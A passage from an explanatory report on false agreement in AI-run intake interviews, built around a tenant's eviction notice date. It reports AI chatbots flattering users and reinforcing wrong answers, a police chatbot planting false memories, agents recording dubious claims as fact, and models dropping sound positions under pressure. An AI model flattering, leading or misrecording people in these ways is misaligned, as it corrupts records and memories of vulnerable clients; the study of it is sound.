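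She also considers whether people now expect computers to share data, in which case those who moved to the second room may have assumed that the first computer would see their ratings, and been polite anyway. Even if they weren't being polite, the result is weak evidence about voice agents, because the desktop computer made no sound and called itself "this computer", never "I". An intake assistant that speaks in a warm voice and thanks the caller behaves much more like a person.

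In a more relevant study, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared a computer interviewer with one that participants believed was human. Participants deferred more to the "human" and tried harder to engage or appease it. David Mirrawana said yes to the insurance salesman partly out of deference and a wish to appease, so a machine may get less false agreement of this kind than a person would, though it could still get some.

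In *Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots* (Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues, 2023), a robot or a human asked 40 people questions that invited a denial or put them in an awkward position. Participants used more indirect politeness when they said no to a human than to the robot. The researchers concluded that this contradicts the theory that people are automatically, "mindlessly" polite to machines.

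*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, cites the same experiment as evidence that people try to save face even with robots. This and the earlier description can both be right if people soften a "no" to a robot, but less than they would to a person. A softened "no" such as "I think it might have been a bit later" still gives the assistant everything it needs to correct the date. It becomes a problem only if the software treats anything other than a plain "no" as agreement.

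People may also keep some kinds of politeness with machines and drop others. Coelho et al. (2026), in *Do We Mitigate Face Threatening Acts*, had native German speakers assemble an IKEA shelf with either a human partner or a robot arm that supposedly understood speech. Participants gave the robot more direct commands, but also made more requests in a standard polite form, such as "Can you...?" With the human partner, they asked for more information and softened what they said in subtler ways.

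### A chatbot that asked people to confirm

The experiment closest to the tenant's situation examined how people responded when a chatbot told them how it had interpreted their answers. Soubhik Barari and colleagues at NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, ran it from July 15 to 17, 2024, and reported it in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*. They randomly divided about 1,800 American adults from a market research company's online panel into three groups. One group answered ordinary survey questions. The chatbot asked the second group to say more about their answers, and the third to confirm the category it had chosen for each answer. Everyone knew that they were dealing with an AI system.

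In the third group, the exchange went like this:

1. The chatbot asked an open question, such as what the most important problem facing the country was, and the respondent typed an answer.
2. The chatbot tried to match the answer to a category from a standard list.
3. If it found a match, it named the category and asked the respondent to tap "Yes" or "No".
4. If the respondent tapped "No", or if the chatbot had found no match, the respondent could choose a category from the list or "None of the above".

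In an illustration of the third step, a respondent types "groceries too expensive" and the chatbot replies, "I interpreted your occupation as being about cost of living. Is that correct?" The word "occupation" must be a mistake, because the question was about the country's problems. But "cost of living" is a sensible category for the answer, so a respondent could easily tap "Yes" to a sentence that is literally false.

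After the survey, three human coders applied the same categories to a sample of 100 answers to each question. The table shows how often respondents and coders accepted the category the chatbot had proposed. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| What the question was about | Respondents said "yes" | Coders agreed | Gap | Wrong categories respondents accepted, if the coders were right |
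|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | 96% | 80% | 16 points | At least 80% |
| Whether the economy was good or bad | 96% | 91% | 5 points | At least 56% |
| Reason for that view of the economy | 96% | 67% | 29 points | At least 88% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% | 32 points | At least 82% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% | 14 points | At least 64% |

The reasons people gave for their view of the economy illustrate how the last column is calculated. The coders rejected 33 of every 100 categories the chatbot proposed, while respondents rejected four. Even if all four were among the 33, respondents accepted the other 29, which is at least 88 percent of the wrong ones.

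The NORC team interpreted the gap as a sign of acquiescence. They also noted that respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5 percent of the time, while the coders applied it to 10 to 40 percent of answers.

That second comparison is weaker evidence, because a respondent who picks a category from a list after the chatbot has failed to find one isn't agreeing with anything the chatbot proposed. She may know which category she meant, or she may feel she should give a proper answer. The researchers also counted these choices against the chatbot when they calculated its overall accuracy. By that measure, respondents were no more generous than coders about news sources, putting the chatbot's accuracy at 66 percent compared with the coders' 71 percent.

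### Were the extra yeses false?

Respondents had an advantage over the coders because they knew what they had meant. Suppose someone explains her view of the economy with the single word "gas", and the chatbot suggests inflation. If she was thinking of prices at the pump, "yes" is a true answer. A coder who sees only "gas" may reasonably decide that it's too vague to classify. In that case the coder is wrong, and acquiescence did not cause the disagreement.

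This explanation works less well for news sources, where the gap was largest. People generally know where they get their news, and it is hard to believe that most of those who watched one channel would let the chatbot record another. More likely, many of the "wrong" categories were close enough for the respondent but not for the coder. The chatbot had trouble with news sources, perhaps because people used different names for the same one, such as "NYT" and "The New York Times". On other questions too, respondents who said no often then chose a related category, which suggests that many of the chatbot's mistakes were small.

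Small mistakes matter less in a survey than in an individual's file. The NORC team found that the categories respondents confirmed were about as common as the same categories in the other groups, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.88, which could be accurate enough for a poll. But recording March instead of April in the tenant's file could affect whether the tenant appears to have missed a deadline.

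With 100 answers per question, the coders' percentages could be off by up to about 10 points in either direction. Chance could easily explain the 5-point gap on whether the economy was good or bad, but not the gaps of 29 and 32 points.

Saving effort may explain more. "Yes" took the respondent to the next question, whereas "No" brought up a list of categories, which for occupations normally has 23 entries. Someone in a hurry would therefore have a reason to accept a category that was only roughly right. For the question about economic reasons, people at desktop computers confirmed the chatbot's choice more often than people on phones, although we might expect phone users to be more likely to accept a rough match. The researchers caution that the two groups may have typed different answers to begin with.

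The chatbot used a model derived from GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and the researchers gave it the names of the categories without any example answers. It tended to put answers into a category even when none clearly fitted. A current model would make fewer mistakes of this sort, so people would have fewer wrong suggestions to accept. They would not necessarily catch a larger share of the remaining mistakes, because they might check less carefully once the assistant was usually right.

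Some of the extra yeses were probably false agreement. Coder error could explain the whole gap only if the coders had misjudged around 30 percent of the categories on two of the five questions, which seems like too many for three people working from the same list. But the experiment can't show how many yeses were false. Measuring that would require the chatbot to sometimes propose a category that the researchers knew was wrong, such as construction for a nurse.

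The experiment didn't have a human interviewer ask a fourth group the same confirmation questions either, so it can't show whether people agree more readily with a chatbot than with a person. It also can't show whether people agreed out of politeness or haste.

### Blunt commands and one-word answers

People who use AI assistants for their own purposes rarely seem deferential. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to sort 249,834 conversations by the user's tone. The conversations came from two weeks in April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot.

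| Tone | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Blunt (bare requests, with no softening or acknowledgment) | 81.5% |
| Neutral | 11.6% |
| Polite (for example, "please", "thank you" or hedging) | 5.6% |
| Rude | 0.9% |
| Deferential (excessively polite or apologetic) | 0.4% |

Users also showed that they could tell a machine it was mistaken. About half of the conversations contained a difficulty or misunderstanding, and in about half of those the user tried to repair it directly, for example by correcting the model or supplying missing information.

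Smaller studies find more variation in how polite people are. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, examined 30 chats in which people followed a recipe with what appeared to be an automated assistant. Sixteen users were "hyper-efficient" and moved through the recipe with messages like "next". Seven were regularly polite, six asked many questions but were only moderately polite, and one was so courteous that they apologized for asking about a quantity.

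People seem somewhat more polite to AI when researchers count polite words than when they sort whole conversations by tone. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users said "please" and "thank you" more than the models did. "Please" became more common after the first message and then declined. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) examined 15,881 ChatGPT conversations and found that users softened their language more than the assistant did, but only by a tiny amount. It also cites 2025 research in which people's politeness toward AI faded faster than it does between people. Comparing users with the model is a weak test of politeness because users are the ones making requests.

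Blunt users may still agree falsely. The hyper-efficient cook who types "next" to get through a recipe might also type "yes" to get through an interview. A one-word "yes" is itself blunt, so if a tenant answered 20 intake questions with "yes", "no" and "ok", Shao and colleagues' system would presumably class her as blunt, whether or not she had understood any of them.

People can also defer without showing it in their wording. The system looked for excessive apologies and heavily hedged requests, but a tenant who assumes that the legal aid office already knows the date of her notice has no need to apologize and just says "yes".

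Giving commands also puts people in a stronger position than answering questions. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter to her landlord knows what she wants and can read the result. If the letter has the wrong address, she will probably notice, and correcting it gets her a better letter. In an intake interview, the assistant decides what to ask and when to stop. She may never see the file, and correcting a month that the assistant got wrong could just lead to more questions.

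Elsweiler and colleagues drew their data from a cooking experiment that had two versions of the assistant, one that waited for requests and one that offered information and steered the conversation. They analyzed only the first because it was more like today's chatbots, and noted that conversations with the second more closely resembled those between people. An intake assistant is much closer to the second, so their finding that most users were terse comes from the version less relevant to interviews.

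Even in these chats, some replies could cause trouble in an interview. When the assistant apologized, the polite users tended to reply with phrases such as "no worries" or "that's okay". This is harmless in a kitchen, but if an intake assistant says, "Sorry, I may have mixed up the dates, so I've put March", a tenant who replies "no worries" has forgiven the mistake without correcting it. Mirrawana also said "no worries" when the insurance salesman asked whether he had understood.

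Shao and colleagues also describe a group of users who left the assistant to sort out a problem. Some accepted whatever it proposed with little comment, and others selected "no preference" when it offered them a choice. "No preference" may be an honest answer to a question about the style of a letter, but a tenant who is unsure of a date needs an option such as "I don't know", which a confirmation question with only "Yes" and "No" buttons lacks.

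### Do some groups agree with machines more than others?

The NORC team compared the chatbot's performance on phones and computers, but not across respondents' languages or cultures. Heyselaar's participants came from one Dutch university, and Coelho et al. recruited only native speakers of German. These studies can't show whether the differences described in the survey research, such as those between English and Spanish interviews, persist when a machine asks the questions.

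Shao and colleagues offer a limited comparison of 19 countries, using an index that rates how prepared each country's government is to benefit from AI. Users in countries with higher scores more often asked the chatbot to explain its output (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used the output as it was (−0.46). People in some countries may be readier to accept what an AI system tells them, but the lower-scoring countries may also have had more users with routine tasks, where there was less to explain. Accepting a chatbot's draft is also different from approving its account of your own life.

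The same caution applies to gratuitous concurrence, which Eades explains as a way of keeping relations with the questioner pleasant. A Yolngu caller might feel she has no relationship with a synthetic voice to protect, and correct it freely. Or she might think the voice speaks for the government or the company that runs the line, and agree with it for the same reasons she would agree with an official. Neither the court cases nor a sample of Americans on a market research panel can show which she would do.

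## How does a sycophantic questioner make false agreement worse?

A false "yes" does less harm when the questioner doubts it. A lawyer who isn't sure a tenant has the date right can ask to see the letter. A sycophantic AI system is less likely to check, and may affirm its own suggestion.

### From a guess to a fact

In the tenant's interview, the process could go like this:

1. The tenant mentions Easter, and the assistant guesses that the notice came in March.
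2. It asks a leading question: "You got the notice in March, right?"
3. The tenant isn't sure, but she says "yes".
4. The assistant praises her and elaborates: "Thank you, that's really helpful. March would fit with the rent you missed in February."
5. It records that the client received the notice in March.
6. It builds the next question on that record: "After you got the notice in March, did you call your landlord?"

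The last question presupposes that the month was March. If the tenant did call her landlord, the honest answer is "yes", and the software could easily count it as a second confirmation of the month. To correct the date, she would have to interrupt a question about something else and take back an answer that the assistant has just thanked her for. Patrick Hoey put David Mirrawana in a similar position by congratulating him on getting covered before checking that he had understood.

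A few questions later, the file might record a notice in March, a phone call after it and a deadline in April. These entries would seem to support one another, even though the dates all depend on one guess.

Sycophancy makes false agreement worse after the tenant has said yes, when the system endorses an answer it should have checked and makes the next "yes" easier to give. The first three steps don't require sycophancy, since any badly written script can contain a leading question and any tired tenant can say yes to it. Praise that came after a "yes" can't have caused that answer.

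Researchers have observed several of the later steps separately. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, coded all 428 turns that a voice interviewer took in interviews with 15 students about their use of AI. It acknowledged or restated an answer in 34.1 percent of its turns and asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9 percent. It also endorsed opinions. When one student described how companies might use AI to train new employees, the interviewer replied that this could "definitely speed up learning processes" and improve accuracy, neither of which the student had claimed. The interviewer was supplying opinions it was supposed to collect, whereas thanking someone for a good example is fairly harmless. The interviewer ran on a 2025 model with a short set of instructions, so the proportions may not hold for newer systems.

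Building on earlier answers is normally a strength in an interviewer. *LLMREI*, a 2025 study of an AI system that asks people what they need from new software, found that about half of its questions depended strongly on what the person had already said. Some also introduced new ideas, such as appointment reminders or a loyalty program. A client who agreed to a loyalty program only out of politeness could end up paying for one they didn't want.

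The evidence on recording is more detailed. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models as personal agents, AI assistants that keep notes on their user across conversations. In a first chat, a scripted user made a dubious claim. The agent then answered three questions in a new chat, where it could see its saved notes but not the earlier conversation. One user insisted that throwing belongings away was never right. The agent saved this as a preference for keeping and cataloging everything, and later recommended that method in a decluttering guide for the user's clients.

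In 38.8 percent of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a fact. In 25 percent, it left out where the claim had come from. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs if the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent if it had not. The agents chose what to save, so some of this gap could reflect which claims they found convincing. When Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 points. The newest models relied on the claim less often, in 40.8 percent of runs if they had saved it and 16.8 percent if they had not.

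Taking a claim back in conversation didn't help much. In tests on one model, it reduced reliance on the claim from 36.3 to 33.6 percent in one of the two agent frameworks, while asking the agent to correct its notes reduced reliance to 30.3 percent. "March" may therefore stay in the file even if a tenant later says "actually, it might have been April."

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for answers that follow a user's stored beliefs when the evidence supports a different answer. The user doesn't have to repeat the belief, because the system retrieves it. In the intake interview, the tenant may never have held the stored belief.

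### What is a "yes" worth?

Suppose the assistant has reason to think, before it asks, that there is a 0.30 probability that the notice came in March. If it did, the tenant will almost certainly say yes, so put that chance at 0.98. The value of her answer then depends on f, the chance that she would say yes if the notice had come in some other month. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

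probability of March after a "yes" = (0.30 × 0.98) / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × f)

Of 1,000 tenants asked whether their notice came in March, 300 did get it that month, and 294 of those say yes. The other 700 got theirs in another month. If these 700 are careful (f = 0.05), 35 of them say yes, so March is right for 294 of the 329 who agreed, or 0.89. If they are agreeable (f = 0.40), 280 of them say yes, and March is right for 294 of 574, or 0.51. The file would contain the same entry in both cases, but in the second it would be wrong almost half the time.

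The 0.40 is illustrative but not extreme, since respondents in the NORC experiment accepted more than half of the categories that human coders considered wrong.

A tendency to agree weakens a "no" much less than a "yes", because people who tend to agree have little reason to say no unless they mean it. Among the agreeable tenants, 6 of the 300 with a March notice say no, compared with 420 of the other 700. After a "no", the probability of a March notice falls to about 0.01, almost the same as for careful tenants.

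A cautious developer might have the assistant ask again. The benefit depends on why the tenant said yes the first time.

| | Careful tenants (f = 0.05) | Agreeable tenants (f = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After one "yes" | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| After a second "yes", if the two are independent | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| After a second "yes", if the same habit produced both | 0.89 | 0.51 |

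If the two answers were independent, each of the 280 tenants who wrongly agreed would have a 40 percent chance of doing so again. Only 112 of them would repeat the mistake, while 288 of the tenants with a March notice would say yes again, so the share of repeated yeses that were correct would be 288 out of 400, or 0.72. But a tenant who said yes because she thinks the office knows best will probably still think so a minute later. If all 280 say yes again, along with all 294 who were right, the assistant learns nothing from the second question.

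Real tenants would fall in between. Suppose about 37 in every 100 would agree to any month, and the rest wrongly agree only 5 percent of the time. After the first "yes", the probability that the month is correct is still about 0.51, and a second "yes" raises it only to 0.53.

Treating repeated answers as independent is therefore a serious mistake, and the loop makes it easy to make. Software that counted every "yes" to a question mentioning March would reach a probability of 0.72 after two answers and 0.86 after three. If one habit produced all three, the correct probability would still be 0.51. Praise makes independence even less likely, because it gives the tenant another reason to repeat herself.

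### The witnesses and the police chatbot

So far the tenant's memory has stayed the same and only the record is wrong. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot that reinforces wrong answers can also change what people report remembering.

Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery, lasting two and a half minutes, and then played Pac-Man for about as long. A quarter of them answered no questions at this stage. The others answered 25 yes/no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

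One group answered these questions in a written survey. Another got them from a scripted chatbot, which just moved on after each answer. The last group talked to a GPT-4 chatbot, which asked the same questions and also commented on the answers. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details. When someone said yes to the question about the car, it told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and praised the person's attention to detail as "commendable".

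After another break, everyone took a memory test, and most took it again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people reported as true.

| Between the video and the first test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot told to agree and reinforce | 36.4% | 36.8% |

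The survey used no chatbot but still doubled the number of false memories, so the leading questions themselves caused much of the harm. The scripted chatbot's effect did not differ significantly from the survey's.

The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement. Both groups got the same questions, and the researchers told both that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. On the same day, the reinforcing chatbot produced 9.6 points more false memories than the other chatbot, a statistically significant difference.

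However, that chatbot also contradicted people when they doubted a false detail. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but when one participant wasn't sure that any of them did, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that the tattoo was easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one. A purely sycophantic chatbot would have accepted the doubt, so some of the 9.6 points may come from pressure on people who resisted.

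The effect was still present a week later, when the reinforced group reported about as many false details as before. The survey group reported somewhat more than before, which cut the gap between the two groups from 14.8 points to 7.6, but the gap with the scripted chatbot was still 8.4. The reinforced group was also more confident in its false memories. On a scale from 0 to 3, its average confidence after a week was 1.12, compared with 0.79 for the scripted chatbot and 0.68 for people who had answered no questions before the first test. If the same thing happened to the tenant, she would answer "March" more confidently when a lawyer asked her about the date a week later.

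Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone answered on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale. But a person who trusted the police chatbot's "records" could choose "yes" without picturing a tattoo, so the experiment can't distinguish deference from a changed memory.

The researchers also built both the false questions and the agreement into the chatbot. Their results show what such a chatbot can do to a witness, but not how often an ordinary interviewer would behave this way. Other designs, such as the chatbot witness interview by Dando and Adam, have to be judged separately. In a later experiment with 180 people, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) found that discussing an article with a misleading chatbot caused more false recollection than reading a misleading summary of it. This is further evidence that a conversation can distort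 memory more than a text does, although the experiment tested planted errors rather than praise for wrong answers.

### Would careful reasoning protect people?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, examined whether a perfectly rational user would do better than these participants, who may have trusted the chatbot too much. They wanted to explain cases in which people became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. Their evidence comes from a mathematical model and computer simulations, with no human participants.

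The user in the model wants to know which of two answers to a question is true, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, picking one of the two answers at random in proportion to how likely she thinks it is.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With a probability called π, it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever claim will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if the claim is false. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random.
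4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each claim multiplies the user's odds on the answer it supports by 1.5, which is 3/5 divided by 2/5. One claim raises her confidence in that answer from 0.50 to 0.60, and a second claim for the same answer raises it to 0.69. Once she has heard twelve more claims for one answer than for the other, her confidence is above 0.99. As she becomes more confident, she states the same opinion more often, and a sycophantic chatbot gives her more support for it.

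Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99 percent sure of the wrong answer. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, half of them did. Even when π was only 0.1, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user had said, was less harmful.

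Two remedies helped but didn't solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues first restricted the chatbot to true claims, but it could still mislead users by choosing which truths to report. They then gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot behaves and let her work out how sycophantic this one was. She was misled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. Sycophancy still misled some users when both remedies were combined.

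An intake interview differs from this model in important ways. The user in the model volunteers her opinions and learns about the question only from the chatbot. The tenant, by contrast, was at home when the letter came and may still have it. She also answers perhaps twenty questions, rather than the hundred in the model.

The model may describe the assistant better than the tenant. The assistant has no memory of the letter, starts with a guess and learns about the date only from what she says. If it treats her answers as impartial evidence when she is only going along with it, it makes the same mistake as the user who trusts a flatterer. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate this case, but the arithmetic behind the repeated yeses applies here too.

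There is also evidence that real people cope with sycophancy better than the model suggests. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. People said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which offered 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who chatted ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 percent had predicted that the chats would move people further apart.

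A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think people benefited because even slanted advice contained useful information, and because they allowed for some flattery. This is reassuring for people who ask a chatbot about investments, but less so for the tenant, because the assistant has no information about when her letter came and can only add its own guess to her memory.

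### How sycophantic are current models?

Models released in 2026 still often give in to users, at least in tests designed to elicit this. In *FIGS* (2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues had an AI system play users who pressured eight current models over five messages each. In one example, a team lead insists, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The models failed in between 26.2 percent (Grok 4.6) and 64.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 percent. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position because the user insisted.

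These rates are probably higher than in everyday use because of how the researchers chose the scenarios. They wrote two versions of each, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed only one version, they kept that one. The timing of the failures matters more for interviews, because 94 percent of those the automated judge identified came after the model's first reply. A test of single questions would miss nearly all of them.

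When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4 to 3.1 percent. But Gemini also ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about their feelings in 41.8 percent of the relevant conversations, up from 5.5 percent. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this, though Gemini's sycophancy rate then fell only to 24.9 percent. An intake office with distressed clients would probably prefer the instructions that asked for both.

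*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in medical conversations. It tested nine models on 1,391 written cases, with a simulated patient who insisted on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2 percent of conversations. The average was 32.1 percent when the wrong diagnosis was plausible, but Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in only 10.7 percent of those conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 percent. When the diagnosis was a disease the researchers had invented, Gemma-3-27B, an older open model, accepted it half the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

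A patient who only expressed doubt changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who suggested another disease. This is mildly encouraging for intake. If the tenant objects to March, a sycophantic assistant will probably give way and at least reopen the date, so the tenants at risk are the ones who don't object.

Tag questions have a less predictable effect. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked models about 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and had each model answer yes or no to different versions of the same question. The study covered 45 models in July 2026 and 106 by October.

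| What the user writes | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |

Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?", while many newer ones agreed less. Claude Fable 5, for example, agreed 32 points less often than with the plain question. But the same models were easily swayed in other ways. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the plain question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh concludes that the newer models are reacting to the form of the tag question and not to the user's wish for approval. The size of the effect depended on how the plain question was worded, and a "no" could mean that the model was declining to choose.

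The 68 percent for "maybe?" is the most worrying result for an interviewer. A tenant who says "It was March, maybe?" needs another question, but her hesitation could make the model more likely to agree with her. However, the result comes from choosing a cat's name, which has no correct answer, so it may not carry over to dates.

In all three studies, the user made the claim, so none of them measured how often a model accepts a "yes" to its own leading question, as happens in the loop. Models could well do this more often than they accept a user's claim. The models in the medical study had to abandon their own diagnosis to agree with the patient, whereas an assistant that has already guessed March can accept the tenant's "yes" without changing its guess.

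### Do the models themselves tend to say "yes"?

A model that readily accepts people's answers is not necessarily acquiescent, meaning prone to answer "yes" to whatever it is asked. We might expect models to have learned this habit from human writing.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-4o, on questions about legal texts. He first offered a choice, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", and then asked whether it was valid, yes or no. In English, all five models chose the negative answer 31 to 203 percent more often in the yes/no version. When he asked whether they disagreed that the clause was valid, four of the five still leaned toward "no", although "no" now meant that the clause was valid. They seemed to favor the word itself. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

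Parikh points out that this design can't fully separate a bias toward the word "no" from real disagreement. Parikh therefore asked about both options in every choice and had the models answer with the letters A and B instead of "yes" and "no". Much of the older models' extra agreement with "right?" then disappeared. For Qwen-2.5-72B, it fell from 16 points to zero, which suggests that the model was biased toward the word "yes". The newer models' resistance to "right?" mostly remained. So there is no general rule that language models favor "yes" or "no".

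Such a lean could still affect an intake file, even if the model never flatters anyone. After the interview, a developer might have a second model read the transcript and answer "Did the client confirm that the notice came in March?" A model that leans toward "yes" may treat the tenant's "I think so" as a confirmation, while one that leans toward "no" may discard a date she remembered well.

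## How can false agreement be detected?

An intake office can more easily estimate what share of its clients' "yes" answers are false than tell whether one tenant's "yes" about March is. To estimate the share, the office could reverse a question for half of its callers, as survey researchers do, but the result would not identify the callers who had agreed falsely. To judge a single answer, the office has to look at what the person said, how she said it and what she was replying to.

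### Answers that can't be true

Incompatible answers are one of the strongest signals of false agreement, because spotting them doesn't require interpreting the person's tone or manners. If the tenant received only one notice but agrees that it came in March and ten minutes later agrees that it came in April, at least one "yes" is wrong.

A tenant may contradict herself without having agreed falsely. She may have received two letters and answered about a different one each time, or remembered the date properly between the questions. The test also misses many false agreements. If agreeable tenants accept a wrong month 40 percent of the time, as in the earlier calculation, one question about a wrong month will miss 60 percent of them. The question could also do harm, as the false details did in the robbery experiment. It's safer to compare answers to questions that the interview needed anyway.

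An assistant could instead ask about something that doesn't exist, such as a "Form 88 notice". A "yes" can't be literally true, but the tenant might reasonably take this as the official name for the letter in her kitchen. A "no" proves little, because people who don't understand a question don't always say yes. *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions* describes research in which older preschoolers tended to answer "no" to questions they couldn't understand. Preschoolers are a poor guide to adult tenants, but there seems to be no better evidence on meaningless questions. Asking about an invented document is also deceptive, and a legal aid office should not deceive clients who need to trust it. A researcher could use such a question in a study and explain the deception afterwards.

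### Echoes and one-word answers

An echo answer such as "Yes, March" or David Mirrawana's "All clear" adds no information beyond what was in the question. But careful people also repeat a word to confirm it, so an echo is only a reason to look for other signs of false agreement.

Two people can also use the same word and mean different things. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some code. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, the modern software, but the lead meant an older version that the client still uses. The word "notice" could cause the same kind of misunderstanding in an eviction case.

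A one-word answer is a stronger sign of false agreement when the question was complicated. If the assistant asks whether the notice came in March and whether the landlord delivered it himself, "yes" doesn't settle either point. The fault here is in the question. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* similarly suggests that interviewers' own actions may contribute to errors that earlier writers had attributed to the respondent and called acquiescence. A detector should therefore examine the question before the respondent.

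Software would do better to compare a person's answers with one another than to treat every short answer as a warning. One-word answers to simple questions are normal, and most people are blunt with chatbots, so a warning based on brevity would flag nearly everyone. Mirrawana joked that he was too old for kickboxing but said only "Yeah, yeah" to the price of the insurance. That change is better evidence of false agreement than the number of words, although people also say less when a subject bores them.

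### Details that don't fit

Geraldine Campbell's reply about affording the insurance didn't fit the question, and Jennifer Wunungmurra's reply about the caution contradicted her earlier "yes". Replies like these can expose a misunderstanding even when the speaker sounds confident.

Software can check some details. If the tenant agrees that the letter came in March 2026 but later says it came just after Easter, the dates conflict, because Easter fell on April 5 that year. The conflict may instead come from a faulty memory or a speech recognition error. Some false agreement produces no conflict, as when the engineer who studied the wrong Torch gave a sensible reply.

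### Delay and hesitation

In *Disfluencies and Gaze Aversion in Unreliable Responses to Survey Questions*, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2012) treated an answer as unreliable if the person changed it later in the interview or on a questionnaire afterwards. Answers with disfluencies, such as "um", were less reliable than fluent ones both on the telephone and face to face, and the signal was stronger face to face. Where people looked while answering also helped identify unreliable answers, but a telephone assistant can't see that.

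The tenant may hesitate because she is trying to remember, so an unreliable answer isn't necessarily false agreement. False agreement can also be quick. *Different styles, different times* (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020) cites research in which giving people an extra mental task increased acquiescence. A tenant who is cooking dinner during the call might say "yes" at once because she is barely listening.

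A detector would have to notice when someone answers unusually fast or slowly for them, after allowing for a poor connection and the length of the question. Unusual timing would show that something had changed, but not why.

### Failure to restate the point

If the tenant says she understands the notice but can't say what it tells her to do, her "yes" is doubtful. The Anunga guidelines relied on the same idea. Teach-back has an advantage over the other signals because people can't answer it with a habitual "yes".

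A person asked to restate a claim may fail because she is upset, finds it hard to put things into words or is speaking her third language. She may also pass by repeating phrases she has just heard. Even if her restatement shows that she understands the claim, she may not believe it. A tenant could accurately explain that the office thinks her notice came in March while believing that it came in April.

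### How could a system combine the signals?

A system could keep a running assessment as the conversation goes on:

1. Record the form of each question, including whether it suggested the answer and how many things it asked.
2. Look for signals in the reply and compare it with the same person's earlier replies.
3. Check the new answer against everything else she has said, including corrections.
4. Estimate the probability that the "yes" is false.
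5. If the probability is high and the fact matters, ask about it in a different way.

The fourth step can use Bayes' rule. Suppose one "yes" in ten is false, so the odds that a "yes" is false are 1 to 9. If echoes make up 30 percent of false yeses and 15 percent of sincere ones, hearing an echo doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 0.18. If a detail that doesn't fit accompanies 20 percent of false yeses and 4 percent of sincere ones, it multiplies the odds by five. Both signals together give odds of 10 to 9, a probability of 0.53.

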